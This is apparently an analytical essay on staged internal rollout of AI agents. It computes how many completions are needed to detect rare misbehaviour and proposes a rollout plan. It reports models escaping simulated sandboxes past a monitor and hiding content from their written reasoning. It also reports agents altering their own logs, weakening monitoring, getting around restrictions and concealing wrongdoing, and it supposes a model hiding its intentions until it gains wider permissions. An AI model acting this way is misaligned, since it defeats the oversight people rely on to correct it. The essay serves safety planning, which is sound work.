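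Records are less useful if the model leaves its reasoning out of them. AISI tests how well models can reason this way by giving them mathematics problems to solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

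AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so the share of all episodes that ended in an undetected escape was:

(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

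This was close to a worst case, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Agents may also interfere with the records. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, though their reasoning remained readable in these cases. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as other security-critical systems. During a rollout, agents should not have permission to change these systems.

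### How many completions a first group needs

The formula for the chance of seeing a harm in a group of volunteers also works for completions. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of completions, and completions are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one case is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Anthropic found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in under 1 in 10,000 completions, and early versions of it being clearly dishonest in under 2 in a million. Using those limits as the true rates gives:

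| Rate of the behaviour | Completions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 63% |
| 2 in a million | About 1.5 million | 2% |

The true rates may be lower, in which case a company would need even more completions. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts by early versions to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A company would need at least 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing such an attempt.

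Suppose each employee runs five agent sessions a day and each session has 200 completions. Ten employees then produce 10,000 completions a day, so they need three days to reach 30,000 and 150 days to reach 1.5 million. A thousand employees would reach 1.5 million in a day and a half. A small first group can reveal fairly common problems within a working week, but it has almost no chance of revealing the rarest ones.

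Real completions are not independent. An agent that fails to get past a restriction often tries again, so cases come in bunches. Suppose the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but each affected session contains five attempts. Then only one session in 250 is affected. Ten thousand completions make up 50 sessions, and the chance of seeing an affected one is:

1 − (1 − 1/250)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

This is much lower than 63%, and the company now needs about 150,000 completions to have a 95% chance. An outage can also trigger the same behaviour in many sessions in one afternoon, while a quiet week may have none.

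The variety of tasks matters too. Suppose one task in 100 can bring out the behaviour and the others never do. If the first group gives the model 50 different tasks, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is risky. Repeating the same 50 tasks a thousand times can't raise the chance of seeing the behaviour above 39%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad response, even if it has not yet produced one. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast what will appear in up to 1,000 times as many. In the best case, 10,000 queries from a first group could give some warning about 10 million. It is less clear how well this would work for long agent sessions, which are expensive to repeat and hard to reconstruct.

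Finally, the reviewer has to notice the event. If monitoring catches only half the affected sessions in the bunched example, the 18% chance falls to about 10%. When AISI counted cheating, it adjusted one of its monitors several times to reduce false alarms. It treats the results as lower limits because the monitor may still miss cases. Before a rollout begins, a company should test its monitor on known examples of misbehaviour, so that it has some idea how much misbehaviour could occur in a week without triggering an alert.

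### An illustrative rollout plan

The following plan is an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It assumes a company with 2,000 staff, a model that has passed its sandbox tests, and the usage described above, including at weekends.

| Stage | Group | Permissions | Minimum before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people with different kinds of work | Read ordinary code and edit separate copies; no open internet; one hour without a person checking | 3 days and 30,000 completions |
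| 2 | 100 people | The same | 4 days and 400,000 completions |
| 3 | The same 100 people | Change shared code after human review; use approved websites; eight hours without a person checking | 7 days and 700,000 completions |
| 4 | All 2,000 staff | The same as in stage 3 | Monitoring continues |

The plan raises the number of users and the level of permissions at different times, so staff can tell which change caused a new problem. A very cautious company might also split stage 3, because that stage adds three permissions at once. No agent at any stage can reach the model's weights or change access controls, logs or monitoring software.

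The table below shows the chance of seeing at least one case by the end of each stage. The second figure in each cell is the chance if cases come five to a session.

| End of stage | Completions so far | Behaviour at 1 in 10,000 | Behaviour at 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 95%, or 45% | 6%, or 1% |
| 2 | 430,000 | Over 99% for both | 58%, or 16% |
| 3 | 1.13 million | Over 99% for both | 90%, or 36% |

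Behaviour that is possible only with the wider permissions can appear only in the 700,000 completions of stage 3. If completions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs twice per million completions is 75%. The plan is therefore quite good at revealing common recklessness but unreliable for detecting very rare dishonesty.

After each stage, two reviewers who don't work for the team releasing the model would read every flagged session and a random sample of the others. They would write down their conclusion before anyone else gets access. Either reviewer could stop the rollout. An outside assessor with access similar to an employee's could check that the company followed the plan.

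Any one of these events would suspend the model for everyone:

- an agent takes an action affecting someone outside the company that its user did not ask for;
- an agent obtains a login or permission that the company withheld;
- an agent conceals what it did, or tries to alter logs or monitoring.

Attempts to get around lesser restrictions are too common for such a strict rule. Suppose the old model makes at least one attempt in 2% of sessions. Reviewers should then expect about three affected sessions among the 150 in stage 1. If the threshold for pausing is seven, the company would pause about 3% of the time when the new model is no worse than the old one, and about 80% of the time when it is three times as bad. The company would also pause if two people independently reported an unexplained change in the model's behaviour, or if the monitoring failed.

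Before a restart, a named person would have to explain in writing what happened and why, and staff would have to search earlier records for similar cases and replay the failed task with the repair in place. One clean replay would be weak evidence that the repair worked. If a model misbehaves in nine of 43 runs, as Mythos 5 did, it would take 13 clean replays in a row to bring an unrepaired model's chance of passing below 5%. OpenAI warns that a replay may also fail to reproduce the original environment exactly, so the rollout would resume one stage lower, or in stage 1 if it had stopped there, with the repair still in place.

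AISI has shown that an organisation can set its restart conditions in public. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the summer's incident and named three changes to make before restarting them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests. The institute made the changes and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations.

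A new snapshot would go back to stage 1 if it was clearly more capable, had new tools or had substantial further training. For smaller changes, the company could repeat only the tests and a short stage 2. The company would need separate rules for evaluations and training runs, where the summer's break-ins began, because those can go wrong even when no employee is using the model.

### What the plan would cost

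The three waits add up to 14 days. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Fourteen days is about 13% of that doubling time, so a company that was always two weeks behind would be using models limited to tasks about 8% shorter.

The loss in research time would usually be smaller than two weeks, because staff would keep the old model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Suppose a new model would raise the factor from 1.9 to 2.1. If nobody had it for 14 days, the research lost would be equivalent to:

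14 × (1 − 1.9 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 1.3 days at the new speed

If the new model raised the factor to 3, the loss would be about five days. That is a serious loss, but a model that changed the company's work so much would also most need a careful introduction.

Competition makes even a small delay harder to accept. If one company delays every model by two weeks and its rival doesn't, the rival gains a little each time. A rule that applied to both would remove most of this disadvantage, but they would still be at a disadvantage against companies in countries without such a rule.

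Two weeks is not long compared with other delays before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help and spot-checked, reports that outside testers got from three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 to about four weeks with GPT-5. Apollo Research had so little time with Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Outside testing and an internal rollout could run at the same time, so the plan need not delay the public release.

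False alarms would also take staff time. If the monitor wrongly flags one completion in 1,000, stage 3 produces 700 false alerts. Reviewing them in one week, at ten minutes each, would take about 117 hours, or about three people working full time. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards for the long-horizon model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. A company could do the same during stages 1 and 2, when there are fewer alerts, but it should check after each adjustment that the monitor still catches the known bad cases.

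### The case for going faster

Supporters of a fast rollout can use the same arithmetic to argue that a company learns fastest by giving everyone the model and watching closely. If all 2,000 employees get the model on the first day, they produce 2 million completions a day. In about 18 hours, they reach the 1.5 million needed for a good chance of seeing a very rare behaviour, whereas the staged plan still falls short after two weeks.

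*Staged release*, an essay about public releases, is sceptical of staging for a different reason. It argues that most new models are only slightly better than the last, so there is little need to make the change gradual. If a company tested for dangerous abilities well, left a margin for error and monitored use properly, staging would seem unnecessary. But it adds that no company seemed to be doing all of this very well, and that staging matters more when testing and monitoring are weak. AISI's December findings suggest that proper monitoring is becoming harder.

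A fast rollout also allows many more failures while the company is learning. At Anthropic's upper rates, 28 million completions in the first two weeks would include up to 2,800 attempts to get around restrictions and 56 clearly dishonest acts. The staged plan's 1.13 million completions would include up to 113 such attempts and two such acts. The staged plan helps only if the company uses the two weeks to fix what it finds, because otherwise the same failures will happen later.

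The argument for speed is much stronger when the model has few permissions. A company could reasonably skip the small first group for a chat version with no tools, and would collect a great deal of evidence about the model's behaviour. But it would learn little about long agent sessions, where the worst incidents have occurred.

### The case that staging is too weak

Other critics would object that the plan is too lax, because a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions could behave well through all four stages and wait for better permissions. No number of clean completions would rule this out, since the arithmetic is valid only if the behaviour has the same chance of appearing at every stage. The reviewers would also work for a company that wants to use the model. If a single failure could be catastrophic, it might be sensible to keep the model in a sandbox, or not to use it, until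 there is better evidence about what it is trying to do.

For a model with such abilities, this objection seems right. Staging works only if the first failures are small enough to survive. Drug trials have the same limit, since nobody would give even one volunteer a drug with a real chance of killing thousands. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in August 2026 mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, so the argument for staging could weaken as models improve.

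The case for staged rollout is much stronger for the failures that companies have reported. Most of the misbehaviour Anthropic found in internal use of Mythos Preview came from an agent pushing too hard to finish its task, and the agent made little effort to hide it. OpenAI's long-horizon model behaved similarly during limited use, and the company paused it before giving it to more people. A small, varied first group with few permissions has a fair chance of revealing this kind of recklessness within days. Losing a day or two of research per model is a small drawback by comparison.
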